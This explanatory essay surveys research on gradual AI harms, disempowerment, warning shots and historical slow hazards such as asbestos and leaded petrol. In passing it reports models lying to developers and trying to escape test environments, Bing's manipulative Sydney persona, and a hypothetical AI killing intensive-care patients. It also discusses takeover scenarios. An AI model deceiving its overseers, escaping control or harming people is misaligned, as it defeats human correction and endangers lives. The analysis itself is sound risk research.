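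Small effects may also build up in one person's use of AI. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a test of single replies would find nothing wrong. But over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts, and the user finds it harder to consider others. If enough people use AI like this, even a modest effect could make it harder for a society to agree on anything. Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate. They don't assume repeated use is harmful, and they cite studies in which people felt less lonely, at least for the moment, after using AI companions.

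### Harms that slow the response

A closely related danger is a polycrisis, a set of crises that make one another worse. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) breaks the threat into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the parts, and the total will be large enough to cause or amount to a catastrophe. He argues only that this is plausible enough to deserve study.

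Bales assumes that power stays spread among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow with the help of AI tools, and that no AI has limitless ambitions. Many people expect gradual change to be safe in conditions like these.

His most useful argument is that some harms damage society's ability to deal with others, and his four examples affect different steps of the response chain. Rich people can protect themselves from many problems with private hospitals and gated communities, so some of the most powerful people may be slow to notice those problems. Disinformation makes it harder to find the cause of a harm and agree on a remedy. Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the government that has to act. Every emergency uses up staff, money and attention that other problems need, as Covid did when it left Britain's health service with little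 spare capacity.

Delay alone could cause a catastrophe. In the earlier example of a harm that doubles every four years, a response succeeds if it takes seven years but fails if it takes 14. Other harms could cause that delay by making each step of the response take twice as long, even if the original harm grows no faster.

Bales regards his paper and Kasirzadeh's as complementary. Kasirzadeh reasons from the general theory of systems and then tells a deliberately speculative story about 2040. Bales works at a level between the two, with mechanisms such as the link between inequality and unrest, which historians and economists have studied in real societies. Unlike Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, his requires neither a trigger nor a collapse. The interacting harms he describes might allow a few people or states to gain extreme power and keep it, and basic services could keep running under such a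 permanent dictatorship. The harms might also lead competing organisations to hand most decisions to AI, or leave society too disorganised to stop an AI takeover that it could otherwise have resisted.

On this account, people have to protect their ability to respond before it deteriorates, because every later correction depends on it. Bales tentatively suggests concentrating on preventing extreme concentrations of power and preserving society's capacity to reflect and cooperate. A government following this suggestion might fund independent statistics or secure elections even while some other AI harm was doing more immediate damage.

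Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might prompt careful regulation that also reduces other harms, and that AI might strengthen governments and computer security. He deliberately leaves out most such benefits because he wants to know how things could go badly, and he compares this to NASA studying how a mission might fail. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it can't show how likely they are, because that depends on the effects he leaves out.

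### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but that institutions' need for people to function may matter even more. A company or government that badly mistreats the people it relies on weakens itself. This protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

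| System | Why it serves people now | What AI could change | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, whose wages pay for much of what firms sell | AI does the work, and wages shrink | The power to strike, boycott and spend |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI creates, selects and spreads ideas | A limit on how harmful a successful idea can be |
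| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | AI provides the revenue, administration and policing | The power to withhold taxes, refuse orders or revolt |

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. About 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, even as machines took over a great deal of human work. That stability may not last with AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines did narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. If AI can do nearly all mental work, people may have nothing more complex to move on to.

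The cultural argument is more speculative, but it has a small real example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later AI models. Some models from other companies now adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread with help from people who found it interesting, but it persists partly because AI models reproduce it easily. A dangerous ideology might one day spread the same way with much less help from people.

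This can happen without anyone planning it. A company whose managers check every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that relies on human analysts fears falling behind a rival that doesn't. Employers who hire people also have to pay a minimum wage, follow safety rules and make social security contributions, but they have few such duties when they use AI. Some of the change could start before AI can do the work. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, so employers will find fewer people to hire and will need AI more.

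If AI takes people's jobs, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would then depend for everything on a government that needs them much less than it does now. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has good reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and that reason weakens when the money comes from AI companies instead. Some oil-rich states already work a little like this, since they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing most people. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, so each loss of human influence makes the others harder to resist.

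This makes some natural remedies look doubtful. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the same scenario as a chain from capable AI through job losses to a loss of autonomy. It places much of the prevention late in the chain, in managing how AI enters society and making sure that people can meet their needs. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, meeting people's needs isn't enough and could even make people easier to ignore.

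People would have to act while institutions still need them, which may be well before they feel any worse off. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. Workers would have the most leverage while their wages were still rising, and so would have little reason to use it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario around 2049 in which governments make a similar mistake by rushing emergency relief to visibly collapsing industries while overlooking people's slow disappearance from the economy.

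People may start to lose influence before they lose jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants well before they compete with AI working alone. If the humans in those teams mostly accept what the AI proposes, important work could drift away from human values while employment figures still look healthy.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people who lose influence are permanently disempowered only if they also lose every realistic means of regaining it. They could remain numerous, prosperous and formally in charge while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI may own. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it. They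 say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment altogether.

Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that institutions would have incentives to neglect people they don't need, but not that those incentives would overwhelm everything else. Institutions do sometimes look after such people. Pensioners do little paid work, yet few elected governments dare to cut their pensions, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still need workers, who expect to grow old themselves, and that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. But then the outcome depends a lot on how good institutions are when AI arrives, which people can still influence.

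### Would people just watch?

Petr Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like these leave out much of what people would do. His main examples are Kasirzadeh's paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*. He says they include only feedback loops that make the harm worse, and that they show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, with people as "relatively static onlookers".

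Jedlička can point to many historical counterexamples. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand limits on AI. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the workers earlier machines displaced. He can imagine politics splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and a resistance movement of people who have lost out.

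His charge isn't entirely fair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she says researchers still need to find out when counteracting feedback can no longer contain the damage. She also mentions citizens who resist surveillance, although she expects governments to respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, unions, protests and revolution. But Jedlička is right that there is a big gap, because both papers give reasons why resistance might fail and neither seriously investigates when it would succeed.

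He doesn't show that resistance would succeed, though. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that nobody can predict how a conflict over AI would end, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it opposed. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps but have never faced a technology that might be cleverer than they are.

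The writers' strike is probably the most informative of his examples, because it supports both sides. The writers won contractual limits on how studios could use AI, so they clearly influenced the outcome. But they won because the studios couldn't make new shows without them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of leverage. If people do 80% of a company's work, a strike can stop at least 80% of its output. If AI later does 90% of the work, a strike by all the remaining workers may stop only 10%, and the company can hold out. However, if nothing can proceed without the tasks people still do, the few people who do them would be very powerful until AI learned those tasks too.

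A lot depends on whether people organise before they lose their leverage. Gradual change gives a movement years to grow, but if wages rise before they collapse, many people may not join until a strike no longer hurts anyone.

### Could a government hold down a revolt?

People without economic leverage could still rebel. Even dictators need human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on crowds joined the crowds instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will take away this last resort. A government could use surveillance to find organisers before a protest began, and autonomous weapons would lack the ties to friends and relatives that can lead soldiers to refuse to fire on a crowd.

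Jedlička objects that they merely assume this would work, and he has a point. They say in one place that a state with sufficiently advanced AI "might be able to" stop unrest in time, and in another that AI-powered security forces would rule out meaningful protest or revolution altogether. They support this only with general research on digital repression and the misuse of AI. They don't analyse any actual uprising or ask whether AI would replace soldiers as early as it replaces office workers. If AI takes most office jobs ten years before it can police a city, the people who lost those jobs will face human police for ten years. If both happen within a year or two, they may have almost no chance to use their numbers.

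The security argument also applies much better to dictatorships than to democracies. Where elections are still fair, voters can choose a government that restricts AI without fighting anybody. Security forces matter only after votes have stopped making a difference, so the security argument can't explain how votes lose their effect. Kulveit and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that politicians may rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry out policy until voters and even politicians have little effect on what the government does. This is plausible, but in a democracy the argument depends mostly on it.

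On the other hand, Jedlička gives little reason to think that a revolt could beat AI-strengthened forces. The British government put down the Luddites with ordinary soldiers. Christiano also raises the possibility that military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. This should worry governments as much as rebels, because a force strong enough to defeat any revolt would also be very hard for its own government to disarm.

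### Would every country go the same way?

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because countries differ so much. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, so it may absorb job losses with less upheaval. China's ruling party tightly controls both AI and public debate about it. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures.

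Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode such differences. If some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be in the countries where people have the least influence. Neither side measures how strong this pressure would be. Countries with high taxes and strong unions have stayed rich for decades alongside countries with neither, so competition doesn't force all countries to adopt the same policies. But AI may give countries a much bigger advantage than low taxes did, and a country that fell far enough behind might struggle to defend itself. Still, a country that prospered while keeping people in charge would be a valuable example to the rest.

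Jedlička suggests that people may react to advanced AI before it exists. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of such AI changes politics enough to redirect the technology. A prediction of disempowerment could then help prevent it, as Schubert says of other predictions of disaster. That point would also be the best time for a movement to form, because companies and governments would still need the people in it. But Jedlička accepts that the social singularity might not happen, and that people may ignore the warnings.

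## Would a slow harm be noticed?

Before people can organise against a harm from AI, they have to notice it and work out that AI is causing it, which are the first two steps of the response chain. Slow growth helps much less if people react to how fast a harm is rising than if they react to how large it is. Some of the best evidence on what people notice comes from research on the weather, which is changing slowly and which scientists have long measured.

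### How quickly does the unusual become normal?

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues studied how quickly people get used to unusual weather. They used more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States, written between 2014 and 2016, to measure how much people in each county talked about the weather. Unusually hot or cold weeks prompted fewer posts in areas that had had similar weeks in recent years. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of roughly the past two to eight years.

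They might have stopped posting because they had adapted, for example by buying air conditioners. To check, the researchers used software to rate the mood of the posts. Extreme temperatures still worsened people's mood, even where they no longer remarked on the weather. In Kerlin's *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, Moore says that people seem to get used to changes they would rather not have. So a harm may still be hurting people after they stop complaining about it.

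Moore calls this a "true boiling-frog effect", after the story that a frog will jump out of boiling water but sit in slowly heated water until it dies. Real frogs don't behave like this. A frog dropped into boiling water would probably be too badly injured to jump out. In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a frog stayed in slowly heated water if he had removed its brain, but an intact frog tried to escape.

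A simple calculation shows why the findings about people are still worrying. Suppose people compare this year's harm with the average of the previous five years, and become alarmed if it is at least twice as bad. A harm that doubles every year is always about five times the average, so they notice it quickly. A harm that doubles every four years is always about 1.6 times the average, so they never become alarmed, even after it has grown a hundredfold. On this assumption, slow enough growth prevents people from noticing at all, rather than just delaying it.

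Societies don't rely only on casual impressions to notice harm. Twitter posts show what people find worth mentioning, which is different from what they believe or vote for. Many people who have stopped remarking on hot weather still worry about climate change, because scientists compare today's temperatures with those of the nineteenth century. A slow harm is much easier to notice if somebody recorded conditions before it began.

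How experts present the record also matters. In 2025 the psychologists Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues published experiments in which about 800 people saw either charts of gradually rising temperatures or charts of whether a lake had frozen each winter. The charts reflected equivalent warming trends, but people who saw the yes-or-no lake data thought climate change had had a bigger impact. The difference was 0.4 standard deviations, so a typical person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about two-thirds of the temperature group. Further experiments suggested that the yes-or-no data made people see a sudden shift where there was only a gradual trend.

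A regulator could use the same method for AI, for example with the electricity companies whose engineers retire while AI maintains the control software. A chart of the average number of engineers might attract little attention, but a yearly test of whether each company can restore power without AI would produce a list of companies that used to pass and now fail.

### Crises without a start date

Even if experts notice a slow harm, governments may not treat it as urgent. The political scientists Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard call this kind of problem a creeping crisis, which they define as a threat to something a society values or needs to survive. In their definition, the threat develops over time and across borders, smaller events give early signs of it, attention to it varies, and the authorities respond only partially or inadequately. Unlike a hurricane, a creeping crisis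 doesn't force a government to act on a particular day, and officials can deal with each small event separately without ever dealing with the threat behind them.

Cybercrime has some of these features. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) notes that losses reported by the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Experts surveyed by the institute expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. For 2028, they expected $50 billion with rapid progress, more than twice the 2025 figure, but only $35 billion with slow progress. The slower rise would give people who judge by recent years less reason for alarm.

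The FBI's total shows that losses are rising, but the cause is much harder to identify. Criminals may be using AI to write more convincing messages, victims may be reporting more of their losses, or people may be keeping more of their money online. The experts' forecasts of 2026 losses under slow and rapid AI progress differ by only $6 billion, so a government could hardly tell from the total which was happening.

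A sudden disaster can be confusing too. One campaigner for a pause in AI development imagines an AI that runs intensive-care machines and decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. It kills them in different ways, so one hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the common cause, many people have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story.

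Even after investigators know that an AI did the damage, engineers still have to learn why. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It) that AI companies are bad at finding out why. They compare the companies with NASA after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and traced the fire to its probable causes, including a damaged wire near a leaky cooling line. Six of the seven spacecraft they later sent to land on the Moon did so. By contrast, when an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without learning exactly what produced it.

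This is a serious problem for anyone trying to build a safe model, but less of one for the rest of society. Aviation regulators can ground a type of aircraft before they know why one crashed. Likewise, a government could ban hospitals from letting AI control intensive-care machines as soon as it knew that an AI had killed patients.

### What a warning shot needs

Many people hope that a warning shot will make up for all this by turning a slow harm into an event that nobody can ignore. In August 2026, a group of researchers who favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development listed eight conditions for a successful one:

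1. **Likely.** There is a realistic chance that the event will happen.
2. **Timely.** It happens while people can still prevent the catastrophe.
3. **Visceral.** It makes a strong impression.
4. **Sudden.** It happens quickly enough for people to experience it as a single moment.
5. **Unexpected.** It surprises people enough to make them reconsider their beliefs.
6. **Attributed to AI.** People believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
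7. **Backlash.** It turns people against further AI development.
8. **Ready policy.** Well-placed advocates already have a workable response to offer.

One of their cases is a cyberattack in which AI helps disrupt a service people depend on, such as water or power. The grades below, which are rough judgements, compare a single severe attack with a gradual rise in smaller ones.

| Condition | One severe attack | A gradual rise in attacks |
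|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | Yes |
| Timely | Probably | At first, but perhaps not by the time it convinces people |
| Visceral | Yes, if daily life stops | Mostly no |
| Sudden | Yes | No |
| Unexpected | Only if the damage or the AI's ability is surprising | No |
| Attributed to AI | Probably | Unclear |
| Backlash | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Ready policy | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

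Hackers could already attack infrastructure without AI. In 2015 they cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, and the company stopped pumping until it could recover. AI has since made skilled attacks easier. Hackers who breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 used AI coding agents to exploit weaknesses in their systems.

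The Ukrainian attack was technically more sophisticated, but the pipeline attack made a much bigger impression on the public. The criminals never touched the pipeline's control systems, yet drivers queued for petrol, prices jumped and the White House got involved. People respond when their own lives are disrupted, and a gradual rise in attacks may spread the disruption so thinly that few people feel much of it at once. For example, a town might lose its water for an afternoon, and a month later a hospital elsewhere might cancel appointments.

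A gradual rise in cyberattacks would clearly be neither sudden nor surprising. Experts have warned about them for years, films have made them familiar, and each attack would be only a little worse than the last. Even a single severe attack might not surprise people unless it did exceptional damage or the AI behind it showed an ability nobody expected.

It is harder to say whether people would blame AI. Investigators can sometimes recognise an AI agent by its speed, as they did in the Mexican case, or learn about it from the company that provides the model. The researchers think AI will almost certainly play some part in the next attack on critical infrastructure. But if every attacker uses AI, people may come to see it as no more remarkable than the attackers' use of the internet. Showing that AI caused a gradual rise in attacks would require a statistical estimate of how many would have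 happened without it, and such an estimate probably won't move the public.

A backlash is doubtful in both cases. After disclosing that hackers had misused its Claude model, Anthropic argued that the abilities that help attackers also make it crucial for defence. Many governments would probably agree and buy more AI. If the attack came from a hostile state, the public would probably direct its anger at that state.

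The researchers would consider this response a failure because they want to stop AI development, but someone who wants better computer security could consider it a success. Within three weeks of the attack on Colonial Pipeline, the US government announced its first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines. The rules addressed the danger people had seen, though hardly anyone turned against computers. Backlash is therefore necessary only for people who want to restrain the technology. For anyone else, the response succeeds if it reduces the harm, which more AI might or might not do.

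The last condition depends on what people do before the event. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the United States toppling the government of Iraq after the September 11 attacks. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but they gave an excuse to some American officials who already wanted to topple its government. Similarly, a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI might lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough politicians already wanted one. It might also lead to a useless policy that happened to be ready.

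The eight conditions make a successful warning shot look very unlikely, perhaps more unlikely than it is. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each condition, it would meet all eight only about 17% of the time. But people sometimes respond to events that don't meet every condition. The researchers also accept that society might recognize the danger without a sudden event, though they think this would be much harder.

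Gradual change also allows for many warnings. If each of 20 incidents has a 5% chance of prompting a serious response, the chance that at least one does is 64%. But people may get used to the incidents. If each incident is only four-fifths as likely to prompt a response as the one before, the overall chance falls to 22%. So the value of repeated warnings depends a lot on the kind of habituation that Moore and colleagues found.

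### Who decides that it was a warning?

The writer Gwern Branwen has a more basic objection to waiting for warning shots. He argues that people infer a warning shot from an event and can't observe it directly. His example is Bing's Sydney personality, which threatened users but couldn't carry out the threats, so many people found it funny. Someone already worried about AI might see an early sign of hostile behaviour where others saw a bug that Microsoft could fix.

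A near miss does little harm, so people can always conclude either that they were lucky or that the safeguards worked. People can draw either conclusion from the Cold War's false alarms. After many industrial accidents, investigators find a long series of earlier faults that workers had noticed but tolerated because nothing terrible happened.

Gradual harm from AI may be especially easy to overlook, because weak systems fail in unimpressive ways. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. Models have already lied to their developers and tried to escape from test environments, and people once expected such behaviour to alarm the world. If Anyone Builds It describes humanity's response as "more or less, a collective shrug". The behaviour was usually rare and confined to artificial tests, so people always had a reason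 not to worry. A slightly more competent attempt next year would attract little attention.

Doctors also disagree about what a symptom means, yet they can agree in advance that a certain test result calls for treatment. Governments and companies could likewise decide now what they would do if, say, a model copied itself to an outside computer without permission. People could still argue about whether the event counted, but having decided in advance would make it harder to explain away.

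It would help if people at least heard about the same events. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* examines whether that is still possible when algorithms show each political group a different version of reality. If half the country hears that an AI attacked a power grid and the other half hears that the government staged the attack, the first two steps of the response chain may succeed for some voters and fail for others.

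### What forecasters expect from warnings

A few forecasting studies directly address what a warning would mean. In 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. One question was about "escalating warning shots", meaning two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second within three years of the first. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The thresholds for the second were ten times as high.

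The sceptics gave this a 0.25% chance. If it happened, their median estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction or a near-total, lasting collapse by 2100 would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. They had generally expected AI to do little harm by 2030 and society to respond well to early signs of danger, so two growing disasters would prove both expectations wrong.

The disasters raised the concerned group's median estimate to 37% when participants spent no more than ten minutes on the question, but lowered it from 28.4% to 17% when they spent about an hour. Perhaps the extra time led some of them to consider how strongly governments would react. Participants still disagreed widely, with one putting the risk after such disasters at 90% and another at 6%.

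The numbers also don't isolate the effect of a warning. Someone who becomes more worried after a disaster may think it makes the world more dangerous, or may take it as evidence that the world was already more dangerous than they had thought. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants combined the two.

A second study from the institute asked about a harm that could build up more quietly. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used the term "administrative disempowerment" for cases in which AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life. The event counts if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of the following:

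- freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population, or 0.5% of the country's output, for over a year;
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election;
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months;
- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months;
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

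Five concerned experts gave this an average chance of 37%, and said it would make them nearly twice as worried about human extinction. They apparently did not expect it to prompt a response that would make the world safer overall. Such a harm could be harder to recover from than a deadly accident, because the people with the most reason to object might have lost their money or their vote.

The event would affect the eight superforecasters far more on average, multiplying their estimates of extinction risk by 13. But almost all of this came from one person, who would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven would, on average, hardly change theirs. Samples this small can show what people disagree about, but they can't establish whether a warning would help.

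McCaslin and colleagues also asked superforecasters about a scenario in which AI unintentionally kills more than a million people by 2050, and a panel of experts later finds that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. Seven superforecasters gave this about a 6% chance, and on average they would multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 23 if it happened. One strong opinion again pushed up the results, but the question is useful because it separates the harm from the response.

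### Concern without a disaster

Some people who worry about AI think governments don't necessarily need a disaster before they act. One argues that concern has grown for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. The will to restrain AI could come from job losses, public statements, or events less harmful than a disaster, such as the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Politicians would also have a personal reason to act if they understood that AI could kill them too.

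The institute's 2023 study provides some evidence for this. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates of the risk during the study, and three of the six said they did so because of policy responses to AI. The public and policymakers had begun to pay much more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model that March. They had seen what the new models could do, even though no disaster had happened.

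The institute's 2026 survey suggests that experts expect some government action before a major AI disaster. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Experts also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event does happen, they gave a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031, which makes the overall chance by 2031 roughly 16%. A single restriction might not do much, however.

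The public gave such a disaster only a 35% chance by 2050, so it would probably surprise ordinary people more than experts. But slow-moving harms might persuade few of them. A critic of the optimistic view says most people form their beliefs emotionally and need a visceral experience to change them, though the events behind it needn't be real. A vivid film or a detailed scenario might have some of the same effect as a disaster.

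The precedent optimists cite most is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. This shows that leaders can understand a danger from theory alone. But the United States responded by building the bomb, partly because it feared Germany would build one first. After the war, the Americans and the Soviets both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they couldn't agree on the details and built tens of thousands of warheads.

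## How quickly were earlier slow harms corrected?

Industrial hazards that build up over decades are probably a better guide than nuclear weapons to how long people take to correct a slow harm, because the danger of nuclear weapons was obvious once the first bomb had exploded. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected histories of 14 hazards, including asbestos and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and a later volume added leaded petrol.

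In these three cases, somebody noticed the danger early. Large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879, and 19 years later a British factory inspector reported that the dust was injuring workers. A chemist warned the US government about leaded petrol in 1922, about a year before industrial production began. In 1974, two chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. That was 11 years before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer.

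The later steps of the response chain took much longer.

| Harm | First credible warning | Broad agreement | Binding action | Effect | Warning to binding action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion, worldwide | 1974 | About 1985 | 1987 | Chlorine in the lower atmosphere falls from 1994; full recovery after 2050 | 13 years |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922 | 1970s | 1970s | Lead in people's blood falls from 1976 | About 50 years |
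| Asbestos, Britain: first rules | 1898 | 1930 | 1931 | Little, because inspectors rarely enforced them | 33 years |
| Asbestos, Britain: full ban | 1898 | 1964, for the cancer mesothelioma | 1999 | Deaths peak 50 to 60 years after imports do | 101 years |

The dates of broad agreement are rough because experts, companies and governments agreed at different times, but the overall pattern is clear enough. The European Environment Agency concluded that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information.

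### Asbestos

*Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, recounts that officials ignored the inspector's 1898 report, though they didn't dispute it. A year later, a London doctor saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with damaged lungs. The man said that the other nine people in his workroom had all died at around 30, but nobody checked his account. In 1906 the doctor told a government inquiry that the disease was less likely to occur now that factories took more care over dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. By 1918, North American insurers had seen enough evidence of harm to stop covering asbestos workers.

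In 1930 a British government study found lung scarring in 66% of workers who had spent at least 20 years in the asbestos industry. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules the next year, but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, although insulation workers and others who used the finished product were often at greater risk.

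Companies kept repeating the doctor's argument of 1906. Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so whenever researchers proved that workers were dying, companies could say that the dustier factories of the past had caused the deaths. Nobody could refute this without waiting another few decades.

A long delay between exposure and illness also makes a growing harm look much smaller than it is. Suppose the use of a material doubles every 10 years and people fall ill 40 years after exposure. The people falling ill today were exposed when use was a sixteenth of its present level. If there are 100 cases this year and the government bans the material immediately, roughly 21,600 more people will fall ill over the next 40 years. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965, when most experts already accepted that it caused mesothelioma, instead of in 1993 would have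 spared some 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims.

A television documentary seems to have done more to tighten British asbestos controls than some of the science did. An official committee recommended tighter controls in 1979. Three years later, the documentary followed a 47-year-old woman who had contracted mesothelioma after working in an asbestos plant for a few months. The government responded to this visceral case by carrying out the recommendations the committee had already made.

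### Leaded petrol

A dramatic early warning about leaded petrol failed to end its use. In October 1924, five workers died within days of one another at an American plant that made the lead additive, and 35 more had severe symptoms, including hallucinations. Newspapers covered the story heavily, and New York State banned sales of leaded petrol. But the workers had received large doses, and the companies blamed the poisonings on carelessness or overwork and said that drivers were safe.

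At a conference in 1925, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that leaded petrol would be almost everywhere before the public and the government recognised the danger. The phase-outs in America and Europe came 50 to 70 years after his warning, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

The industry controlled most of the evidence for much of that time. General Motors paid a US government bureau to test the additive on animals, on condition that the additive's manufacturer could comment on and approve the drafts. The bureau also agreed to write "ethyl" instead of "lead". Almost nobody did independent research for several decades. In the 1960s and 1970s, outside scientists showed that the amount of lead in people's bodies, which the industry had called normal, was hundreds of times higher than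 before the Industrial Revolution.

Even then, the main political reason America acted was to protect catalytic converters rather than health, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. Carmakers had to fit the converters to meet new air pollution rules, and lead ruins the platinum in them. Regulators added a health case partly because they feared that somebody would invent a converter that could tolerate lead.

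Cutting the lead in petrol brought benefits quickly. *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that, in surveys that began in 1976, the lead in Americans' blood fell closely in line with its use in petrol. Other countries took longer to phase it out. The British government accepted in 1983 that lead should be removed, but the Oxford Lead Symposium notes that filling stations sold leaded petrol for another 17 years. Algeria, the last country where motorists could buy it, ended sales in 2021, 99 years after the first warning.

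### The ozone layer

The 1974 warning about CFCs was based on chemistry rather than visible damage. It still led to consumer boycotts, and the United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries stopped using CFCs in most spray cans. Other countries kept using them until British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. The European Environment Agency (2003) credits this discovery with triggering the international measures. In 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting CFCs and similar chemicals. By 2020, according to the European Environment Agency, global consumption of the chemicals controlled by the treaty had fallen by 99% from its 1986 level.

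The ozone treaty is the best example of a successful response to a slow global harm, but the ozone layer still hasn't recovered. The chemicals that damage it stay in the atmosphere for many years, so the European Commission doesn't expect full recovery before the second half of this century, more than 60 years after the treaty was signed.

The recovery is also hard to see from one year to the next, and someone who looked only at 2025 and 2026 could easily conclude that the treaty had stopped working. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, reported that the Antarctic hole of 2025 was one of the smallest in decades, with a peak ozone loss of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. Then unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026), an American government science agency, quotes an estimate that the 2026 hole would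 have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had remained at their peak level of 2000.

Monitoring also helps enforce the treaty. From 2012, scientists found more of one banned CFC in the air than they expected, which suggested that someone was making it illegally. Governments took urgent action, and emissions appear to have fallen again. According to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), the WMO now warns that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing.

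### What made some corrections faster?

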